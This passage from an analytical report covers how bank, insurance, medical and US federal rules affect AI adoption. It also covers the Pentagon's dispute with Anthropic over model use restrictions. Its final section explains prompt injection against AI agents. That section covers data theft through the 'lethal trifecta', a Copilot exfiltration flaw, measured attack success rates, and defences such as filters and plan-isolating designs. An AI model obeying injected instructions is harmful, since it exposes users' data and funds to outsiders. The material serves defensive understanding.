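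The bank may then have to repeat the test, because suppliers often update their models. In November 2026, the OCC recognised that one-time validation may not be enough when outputs vary or a supplier changes the model, according to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Repeating the $10,000 test every month would cost $120,000 a year. That is 12 cents per application for a bank that handles a million a year, but $12 for one with 10,000. Validation is largely a fixed cost, so it discourages small banks and minor uses the most.

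SR 11-7 already applied to models that banks bought, but banks can't inspect most commercial language models because the suppliers keep the training data and workings secret. A bank can test a model on its own documents, but it can't easily tell whether the model did well on a public test because the answers were in its training data.

### What changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The consultancy Management Solutions concludes in its *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* that the core of the 2011 procedure survives. Banks have more freedom to match their effort to the stakes, and in urgent cases they may use a model before validation is finished if they control the risk, for example by limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The agencies expect the guidance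 to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers a machine-learning formula that scores borrowers, but not a chatbot or a payment agent. The Federal Reserve leaves banks to work out suitable controls for those through their general risk management. Since April 2026, no federal guidance on model validation has applied directly to the systems that AI developers most want to sell to banks.

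Examiners still ask about AI systems that the new text leaves out. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their AI use in areas such as lending and sanctions screening. Its unnamed sources said the agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, and were gathering information without restricting particular uses. A bank could reasonably expect questions about these systems to resemble the old procedure.

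In November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents, which the federal government now calls "Super Intelligence". The framework has four illustrative risk tiers. According to the law firm Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), the lowest tier covers tools under human control that handle no customer or financial data, and the highest covers highly autonomous systems that could affect customers or money. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore worry an examiner more than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

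The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. But it lists model risk management among the safeguards that examiners may consider, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. Examiners will probably look most closely at payment agents, instant credit decisions and systems that release fraud holds, but they will also look at suppliers. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes the OCC's concern that a supplier may change a model or add an agent while the bank's contract stays the same.

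The agencies are also trying to make it easier for banks to buy technology. They have proposed looser guidance on outside suppliers because they believe their 2023 version discouraged banks from working with newer companies, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. This is a rare official admission that bank supervision put buyers off, but it is based on the agencies' experience and on feedback, not on a count of lost contracts. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has separately asked how its technology examinations can avoid deterring controlled experiments.

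### A standard form of evidence for agents

The guidance doesn't cover agents, so each bank describes and tests them in its own way. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft published in September, proposes a common format. It comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, and Hsu used to run the OCC.

They think that nobody can usefully say whether an agent is reliable in general. A bank should instead claim that an agent is reliable within a stated boundary, which has four parts:

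- how much the agent does without a person, on a scale from T0 (it only reads or suggests) to T4 (it acts without approval at the time);
- the setting, such as suspicious-transaction alerts for ordinary retail customers;
- which of twelve types of action it may and may not take, from reading a file to moving money or creating other agents;
- the controls around it, such as spending caps, logs and human approval.

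One of their worked examples is an agent that investigates those alerts. It may read customer data, draft an explanation and recommend a decision, but an analyst must approve the decision. The agent fails if it invents a fact in a draft, even if its average performance is good. The claim is valid for one month, or until a material change to the model, its tools or its controls.

The evidence comes in three levels. At Level 1, the bank compiles its own documents and settings without running any tests. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own systems, and at Level 3 an independent assessor tests it. An agent's overall level is the lowest it achieves on any part of the boundary. If an independent assessor has tested its spending caps but nobody has tested whether it stays within its setting, its overall level is no higher than Level 1.

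If an analyst approves every recommendation within seconds and never changes one, the agent is in practice working without close supervision. Hsu and colleagues would classify it that way based on the approval logs, even if the bank's policy requires careful review. They also suggest occasionally inserting a harmless wrong recommendation to see whether the analyst notices.

The format could lower the fixed cost of validation because many banks now let staff build agents on a shared internal platform. An assessor could test the platform's limits once and reuse the result for every agent built on it. However, a flaw in the platform would then undermine the evidence for all those agents. The proposal is also untested, since banks have yet to compile these profiles for real agents and check whether the profiles predict failures.

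The paper describes how far some financial companies have already gone without such a standard:

| Company | Reported use of agents |
|---|---|
| BNY, an American bank | 20,000 employees building agents, and more than 125 AI uses in operation |
| DBS, a Singaporean bank | Agents that draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees |
| Stripe, a payments company | More than 1,300 agent-written code changes merged each week after human review |

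These figures come from the companies or, for BNY, from its supplier OpenAI. They count activity, not value or errors. Despite this activity, Hsu and colleagues believe that finance is adopting agents more slowly than the technology justifies, because regulators and others can't easily assess the agents. Their work doesn't measure the delay.

### Insurance

American states regulate insurance, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) coordinates their work. In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI that each state can choose to issue. About half of the states had issued it by late 2025, and a few others, such as Colorado, have their own rules.

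The bulletin states that existing laws against unfair treatment apply to decisions insurers make with AI, including those about prices and claims. Under its guidance, insurers should have a written programme for their AI systems, with senior managers responsible for it. They should test for errors and bias, check whether accuracy declines over time, and keep records that the state can inspect. They should also examine their suppliers and seek the right to audit them.

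Under the bulletin, an insurer doesn't need the state's permission before it switches on an AI system, so any delay comes from the insurer's own preparations. Because much of that work is the same for every system, the insurer may take much longer to approve its first use of AI than later ones.

### Healthcare

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most software that diagnoses or treats disease, such as a program that spots signs of a stroke on a brain scan, before it goes on sale. Most manufacturers apply for *clearance*, which means showing that a product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting days when it is waiting for the manufacturer. The studies that the manufacturer runs beforehand can take much longer.

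The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 in mid-2025, and about three-quarters of them were for radiology. Most do one narrow task, which makes them easier to test. In 2024, the FDA said that none of the devices then on the list used generative AI or a large language model.

Manufacturers can ask the FDA to approve some future changes in advance by submitting a plan that describes each change and how they will test it. This suits a company that intends to retrain its own software that reads medical scans. A company that builds on somebody else's language model would struggle to write such a plan, because it may not know what the next version will change.

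Software that listens to a doctor's appointment and drafts the notes generally needs no FDA clearance, because it handles paperwork, not diagnosis. It has spread quickly. The Permanente Medical Group in California reported that more than 7,000 of its doctors used it for about 2.5 million appointments in a little over a year. By contrast, only two kinds of AI procedure, one for heart disease and one for diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 uses in American insurance claims up to mid-2023.

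This comparison exaggerates the effect of clearance. Many radiology tools don't appear in insurance claims because hospitals can't bill for them separately, which also gives hospitals a reason not to buy them, whatever the FDA decides. Note-taking software saves doctors work that most of them dislike, so it would probably have spread faster than radiology tools even if both had needed clearance.

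Regulatory clearance influences which products companies build. A start-up may face months of studies and review before it can sell software that names the likely disease, but it can immediately sell software that only summarises the appointment and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. An error in the summary, such as a wrong dose, can still injure a patient.

### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act will set stricter rules for uses of AI it classes as high-risk. These include AI used to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, and AI in many medical devices. Providers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and logs, allow for human oversight, and show that their systems are accurate and secure. They will also have to complete a formal assessment before putting a system on the market.

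The duties for credit and insurance were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. It has also postponed the duties for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Neither set applies yet, so neither could have legally prevented a sale. Some firms may have held back in anticipation, and the postponement gives them more time but prolongs the uncertainty.

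### Delay, or a different choice of uses?

The survey by Pan and colleagues showed that finance is one of the heaviest users of AI agents, so validation rules don't keep AI out of banks. The rules could still slow adoption, because banks have large budgets and enormous amounts of paperwork and might have used even more AI under lighter rules. Comparing the same task at a bank and at an unregulated company would give better evidence of the rules' effect.

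The agents at DBS and Stripe prepare work for a person to approve, which is one of the workarounds described earlier. If a bank spends as much on AI for drafting and coding as it would have on automated lending, the AI developer loses no revenue until the bank runs out of staff to approve the agents' work.

A fixed delay lowers revenue from AI but not its growth rate. Suppose a bank's spending on AI would triple every year, and validation makes every use start six months late. The bank's spending still triples every year, but it is always what it would otherwise have been six months earlier, which is about 58% as much (3^−0.5). If only a fifth of the spending needs validation, the total is about 8% lower than it would be without the delay. If the delay on that fifth is one month, the total is less than 2% lower.

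How much validation rules slow AI spending therefore depends on how long approval takes and how much spending has to wait for it. Banks rarely publish their approval times, and the FDA's 90-day target can't be used to estimate how long a bank takes to approve a chatbot. Recent reporting makes a long average delay seem unlikely. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) described banks in October as competing to adopt AI agents. It also quoted an adviser at the accountancy firm Grant Thornton as saying that adoption was often outpacing controls. Advisers who help firms with controls have an interest in saying so, but unnamed regulators and bankers in the same article were also worried about how fast AI was advancing.

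### Could clearer rules speed up adoption?

Rules can also help AI sales, because a bank that doesn't know what an examiner will ask may prepare for the worst or put off the project. American Banker makes this argument about the April exclusion. It approves of dropping a procedure that didn't fit language models, but warns that examiners will still expect each bank to have some way of testing and monitoring the models.

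Small banks would probably gain the most from clearer validation rules, since they can least afford to design their own tests. The OCC has said it wants the benefits of AI to be available to all the banks it supervises "rather than only a few", according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

Large banks were racing to adopt agents six months after the exclusion of generative AI in April, which suggests that the lack of rules isn't a serious obstacle for them. They can test an internal agent, limit its access and judge the risk for themselves. Judging the risk is harder when the agent belongs to another company. A bank that receives a payment request from a customer's agent can't inspect that agent's controls or read its approval logs, so it has to rely on somebody else's evidence or refuse the request. A common standard would probably help more with other companies'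 agents than with internal agents at banks that already build their own standards.

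## Do US federal rules slow AI use in government?

Banks design most of their own AI tests, but US federal agencies get instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees them. In two memoranda in April 2025, OMB told agencies to adopt AI faster while controlling the riskiest uses. In December, it issued a third memorandum on truthfulness and political bias.

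### What counts as high-impact AI

The first memorandum, M-25-21, is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Its strictest requirements apply only to *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. For example, an AI system used to decide whether a veteran qualifies for a disability payment is high-impact, but a chatbot that shortens staff emails isn't.

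OMB lists 15 kinds of AI use that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency can decide that a particular use doesn't meet the definition, but must explain why in writing. Having an employee approve each decision doesn't automatically exempt a use.

An agency with a high-impact use must follow seven minimum practices:

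1. Test the system before deployment. If the supplier keeps the model's workings secret, the agency can put questions to it and study the answers.
2. Write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. Somebody at the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the system after launch.
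4. Train the staff who operate it.
5. Keep it under human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people affected by its decisions a human review and a chance to appeal.
7. Let users and the public comment on it, where appropriate.

None of these practices sets a minimum accuracy. A system that errs once in a million decisions needs the same assessment and appeals process as a system that errs once in twenty. More reliable models should pass the tests more easily, but they won't save agencies much of the other work.

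Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the practices or stop using the system. Small, short pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. The memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems.

### How a supplier gets in

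The second April memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), covers purchases that agencies advertised from 30 September 2025 and renewals of older contracts after that date. Contracts must bar suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's private data without the agency's consent. Agencies should also avoid depending on one supplier and, where feasible, see a product work in realistic conditions before buying it. Ordinary software with some AI inside, such as a word processor that corrects grammar, is exempt.

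OMB's December memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), carries out the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the language models that agencies buy to be politically neutral and truthful. They must also "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", which on paper makes calibration a condition of federal sales.

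The condition is weak in practice. Suppliers have to provide an acceptable use policy, a model or system card, instructions for users and a way to report bad answers. Large developers already publish most of this. An agency may also ask for honesty and accuracy scores and use them to choose between offers, but OMB sets no minimum score. The agency can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by March 2026, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

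Suppliers of cloud-based AI also need a security authorisation through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). An outside assessor traditionally checks a long list of controls, such as how the supplier encrypts data, restricts logins and repairs security flaws. Each agency still decides for itself whether to authorise the product, but it can reuse the assessor's evidence.

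Federal security authorisation has often taken a year or more and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A supplier that expects $100 million in federal sales can easily afford to spend $1 million on it, while one that expects $500,000 probably won't apply. The process mainly checks security, such as how well a supplier protects passwords, rather than accuracy, so a chatbot that invents court cases could still pass.

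The government has made FedRAMP authorisation easier to get. In 2025, the programme began replacing some of the paperwork with automated checks and gave priority to AI products. Developers can also sell their models through cloud services that are already authorised, as OpenAI has done through Microsoft's.

In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies, announced agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic would each charge $1 for a year of access and Google would charge 47 cents per agency. It also opened USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try models from several developers. These measures made trials almost free, but at such prices even a very popular chatbot brings in no meaningful revenue.

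### How much AI do agencies use?

Most agencies publish a yearly list of their AI uses, though the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to. The Government Accountability Office's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) compared the lists of 11 agencies. Their AI uses nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Generative uses rose from 32 to 282, which raised their share of the total from about 6% to about 25%.

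Federal agencies together reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase at 105%, from 1,757 in 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* implies about 2,100 uses in 2024. The 1,757 figure probably leaves out agencies that reported late. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* notes that the first combined list for 2024 was missing the transportation and education departments.

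Even the smaller increase overstates the growth in use. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects it had left out before. Without NASA, the government total still grew by about half.

The lists also include projects that haven't started or have ended. CDO Magazine counts more than 1,800 uses in operation or in pilots. About 9% of the total had ended, so roughly 40% hadn't started.

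The number of AI uses that agencies report is a poor guide to their spending. An agency can report common commercial products together, so a chatbot for 10,000 employees may add no more to the count than a small experiment. According to an OMB official quoted by FedScoop, more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. But the CIO Council's *AI in Action* reports that agencies had developed about half of their 2024 uses themselves. Some of those may run on commercial models, but others bring AI developers no revenue.

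### What happened at the deadline

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses in 2025, or 12% of the total. The two similar categories that the Biden administration used in 2024 made up about 16%. Agencies exempted 110 of the 2025 uses that belonged to a presumed high-impact category. Including those would raise the 2025 share to 15%, so the exemptions may account for most of the drop.

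Agencies often justified exemptions by arguing that the AI output wasn't a "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden-era rules, told FedScoop that this is hard to judge when AI informs a human decision. An agency could say that its employees decide benefit claims even if, like the bank analyst in the earlier example, they approve nearly everything the system recommends.

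The approach of the April deadline did lead some agencies to stop using AI systems, but apparently not many. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what several agencies did:

| Agency | Response |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on the practices for 90 high-impact uses, and ended four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Reported one high-impact use, and said it had paused or ended any that fell short |
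| Energy | Decided that two Microsoft Copilot products at a laboratory were not high-impact after all |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system, while its one remaining deployed use still fell short |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short, but hadn't finished an independent review of its one high-impact use |

Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update and didn't answer FedScoop's questions. Agencies hardly used waivers; FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document search tool that wasn't high-impact. If the practices had been stopping many valuable projects, agencies would probably have asked for more waivers, unless they found it easier to reclassify a use or miss the deadline.

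Agencies had struggled with similar requirements before. According to BABL AI, OMB gave them an extra year in 2024 to bring 206 AI uses into compliance, more than half of that year's riskier uses. Agencies said they had trouble with independent evaluations and impact assessments. They could keep using the systems during the extensions, so the difficulty of complying didn't necessarily reduce AI use.

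### What agencies say holds them back

Agencies told GAO that one obstacle to using generative AI was complying with federal policies while the technology changed quickly, according to a GAO summary. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and suppliers struggle to combine AI guidance with ordinary purchasing rules, and may not know at which stage to assess the risks. In 2025, the White House quoted the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blaming slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

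These complaints suggest that general government processes hold AI back more than the high-impact rules do. Seven in eight reported uses aren't high-impact, yet many of them haven't started either. Large agencies are also expanding their use of AI faster than small ones, which would make sense if the problem were fixed costs or a lack of specialists.

The inventories show that AI use grew quickly under the rules, but they leave out projects that officials never proposed because of the paperwork. Comparing similar uses just inside and just outside the high-impact category would be a better test of whether the rules slow adoption.

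A lack of guidance can also cause delay, as it can at banks. In March 2026, GAO reported that OMB had fully addressed only two of ten privacy problems experts had identified, and recommended more guidance on matters such as auditing AI systems that handle sensitive data (summarised in Collins 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*).

The administration has since pushed for faster adoption. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told national security agencies to work more closely with AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). In August, the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants often doesn't count as high-impact (FedScoop, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*).

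### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The two sides later disagreed about how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

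In February 2026, after negotiations failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products for Pentagon work.

The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one designation illegal. She called it "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

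On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges' view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing military functions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law covered a supplier that openly enforced its own restrictions.

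The restrictions remained in force after the September ruling, despite Anthropic's victory in California. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review. The ruling applies to Defense Department work and doesn't ban Anthropic's products from the rest of the government.

Neither court's decision depended on how often Claude makes mistakes. The Pentagon worried that the model would refuse a task or that its developer would change it, and more accurate answers wouldn't have removed that worry. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation also suggests that a supplier can lose business by publicly criticizing the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Such a supplier could keep the sale by dropping its restrictions,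 even if its models became no more trustworthy.

### How much revenue is at stake?

The federal share of AI revenue is hard to measure because, as OMB notes, agencies often buy models through resellers or as part of other software. A rough estimate suggests it is small. If Anthropic had received the full $200 million from its contract over two years, that would have been $100 million a year, or 0.5% of revenue for a company with annual sales of $20 billion. The largest AI developers now sell more than that.

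Selling full-price chatbots to the whole civilian government would change this only slightly. About two million employees at $30 a month each would bring in $720 million a year. Coding agents for 50,000 federal programmers could add about $510 million a year, at the $856 per developer per month that He's software company was spending. Together, these sales would equal about 6% of the revenue of a single company earning $20 billion a year, and several AI companies would share them. Large military contracts could raise the total.

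The Pentagon's decision could cost Anthropic more than its contract with the department if defence contractors stop using Claude in their other work too, to avoid running two sets of tools. Most would presumably switch to a competitor's model, so the AI industry as a whole would lose much less revenue than Anthropic.

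## Do prompt injection and data leaks hold back AI agents?

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might change how Claude behaves. If a company lets an agent read its email, a stranger might also change how the agent behaves, by sending text that it mistakes for instructions. This attack, called prompt injection, differs from an ordinary error because someone is looking for the agent's weak spots. An agent that handles 99.9% of invoices correctly is very reliable, but it isn't secure if criminals can work out how to write invoices like the 0.1% it gets wrong. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are already developing tools to target agents.

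### Why the problem is hard to remove

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. A database could run text that a visitor typed into a web form as if it were a command. Programmers learned to send commands and data separately, and such attacks are now rare.

A language model doesn't separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an email as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues that developers may therefore never fully fix prompt injection. They can train a model to give less weight to instructions inside an email, but it may still follow them. He advises developers to limit the damage an attack can do, and to avoid language models where a system can't tolerate the remaining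 risk. OpenAI also admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data if the agent has three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to text from outsiders
- a way to send information out.

Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. But an agent that can pay bills or delete files can still do harm without sending any data out.

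Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents, had all three. In June 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw that could have let an outsider get confidential company data without any employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said the flaw had affected no customers.

### How often do attacks succeed?

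If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At 1% per attempt, this is about 63% over 100 attempts. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts.

The security firm Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several AI developers to build a test from 1,130 attacks that people found in a competition. Anthropic ran the test for Claude Opus 5's July 2026 system card. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the rivals' public versions may have had some.

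A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. At that rate, the formula gives a 38% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 20%. The formula overstates the risk when some situations are much easier to attack than others, because repeated attempts keep succeeding in the same ones. In Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a computer screen, all of Opus 5's failures came from one scenario out of 14.

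The table shows how many scenarios attackers breached at least once in Anthropic's tests against adaptive attacks, with the models reasoning before they acted.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

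The browser result of zero breaches in 129 scenarios is impressive, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, by the rule used earlier for self-driving cars. Real attackers usually know less about their target than Anthropic's testers did, and repeated attempts may get them caught. But they can attack many targets at once. If 1,000 companies' agents read the same malicious web page, an attack with a 0.2% success rate would compromise two of them on average.

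Resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, failed in 78.6% of computer-use scenarios within 200 attempts. That equals 11 of 14, so these were probably the same scenarios in which Opus 5 failed once. The Opus 5.5 system card from September reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, though Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

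More capable models aren't always harder to hijack. When the models ran without safeguards, attackers breached 71 of the 129 browser scenarios with Claude Mythos 5, but only nine with the less capable Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6 Sol was barely more resistant than GPT-5.5 on Gray Swan's test. So making models resistant probably takes dedicated work, much as abstention does. Anthropic did a lot of that work itself, which leaves less for outside researchers to add.

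### What the defences cost

Training a model to ignore injected instructions can either improve or reduce its usefulness. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports tests in which one training method raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.7% to 67.0% on one benchmark. A different method lowered the share from 33.7% to 18.3% on another benchmark.

A filter looks for suspicious text before the model acts on it. Filtering is difficult because the same text can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) gives the example of a product review that tells the reader to ignore all other reviews. A translation system should translate that instruction, but a system that summarises reviews must not obey it.

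The right setting also depends on what a mistake costs. Let α be the probability that a suspicious passage is an attack, C_sec the cost of letting an attack through, and C_fid the cost of removing a harmless passage. Removing the passage is cheaper on average when

α > C_fid/(C_sec + C_fid)

Suppose removing a harmless passage costs $10. If an attack on a payment agent costs $990, the filter should remove anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. If an attack on a review summariser costs $10, the threshold is 50%. The agents with the most power therefore need the strictest filters, which also block the most legitimate work.

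Defences against prompt injection can make an agent much less useful. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites a test in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%. GPT-4o is an old model and later filters may be better, but a defence that stops known attacks can still fail against new ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated new attacks against defences that had stopped a fixed set, and attacks started working again against most of those defences. The defences that had looked strongest also tended to reduce usefulness the most.

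Narrow permissions don't require the model to recognise an attack. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from somebody, its permissions should drop to what that person is allowed to do. An agent reading a stranger's email could then answer a question about opening hours but not open the payroll file.

Human approval can stop a harmful action even after the model has been fooled, unless the reviewer approves everything within seconds, like the bank analyst in the earlier example. Approval also takes staff time, and the agent has to wait until the reviewer is at their desk.

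Some newer designs keep outside text away from decisions altogether. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published an early one, CaMeL, in 2025. It works roughly like this:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan.
2. A second model reads the outside text and extracts what the plan needs, such as the amount on an invoice. It has no tools of its own.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan and checks each action against fixed rules.

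An instruction hidden in the invoice might still produce a wrong amount, but it can't add a step to the plan. *CapLite* (2026) tested this kind of defence with 15 small models, and CaMeL let through 20 attacks in 13,935 trials. It used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. (Tokens are pieces of text, and developers usually charge by the token.) CapLite, the paper's own design, let no attacks through and used 17,100 tokens, but completed only 29% of tasks under attack. A looser defence called Progent completed 40.6% but let through 676 attacks.

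Such designs struggle when the agent's next steps legitimately depend on outside text. If an employee tells an agent to do whatever her manager's email asks, a plan written before the agent reads the email can't include the steps it needs to take. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that 34 couldn't handle tasks of this kind. Many office jobs consist largely of reading messages and deciding what to do about them.

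### How permissions limit what developers can sell

A cautious company can still buy an agent that lacks one part of the trifecta. It might use one agent to research competitors on the public web and another to analyse its own sales records. A third could read customers' emails and company files but only draft replies. None of these fully replaces an assistant that reads an email, looks up the answer and sends the reply.

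Suppose an email agent handles 10,000 messages a month and saves a company $2 on each, or $20,000 in total. Suppose also that one message a month is an attack, and that a successful attack costs $500,000. Anthropic found that a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. At that rate, the company loses an average of $15,500 a month to attacks, which leaves a net gain of $4,500. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, the average loss is $1,000 and the net gain is $19,000.

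Now suppose the agent only drafts replies, and an employee reads and sends each one. This prevents the attacks from succeeding, but the employee's time limits the savings to $1 per message, so the company gains $10,000 a month. It should have the agent only draft replies if Sol is its only option, but let the agent send them if it can use Opus 5. Better security would therefore nearly double the agent's value to the company, even if the replies were no better.

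The company also has to bear most of the risk itself. *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of Deliverance AI, which supplies agents, as saying that no vendor can honestly promise to catch every prompt injection.

### Leaks without an attacker

Employees can give away secrets without any attack. In 2023, engineers at Samsung pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and the company then banned generative AI tools on its devices. Companies worry that a supplier will keep the text, train a model on it or lose it to hackers.

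Contracts can reduce much of the concern about how suppliers handle customers' data. Suppliers of the main chatbots generally promise not to train on data from their business versions, and some customers can negotiate immediate deletion. But a court can require a supplier to keep data. In 2025, an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, though the order exempted its enterprise customers.

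Data retention terms can affect which model a company chooses. In the forum thread *Claude Opus 5*, started by alvis, one commenter thought the release mattered most because organisations could get something close to Claude Fable without Fable's 30-day data retention. A forum comment is weak evidence of what companies buy, but it shows why a customer might prefer a slightly weaker model with better terms.

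Fear of leaks may increase AI developers' revenue, because a company that forbids free chatbots often has to offer its staff an approved one, which it usually has to pay for. But the fear can also lead customers to spend their money elsewhere. Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, said in February 2026 that countries and companies were starting to weigh control over their own systems against "raw intelligence", according to TechTarget's *AI security worries stall enterprise production deployments*.

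### What buyers have done

At the same Cisco event, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies were adopting AI surprisingly slowly given what it could do, and that he had been naive to expect faster adoption. He said nobody had a great answer to balancing security and data access against usefulness, and that somebody might need to invent a new approach. He predicts in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says Full AI Companies Are Possible* that organisations will keep limiting AI until this happens.

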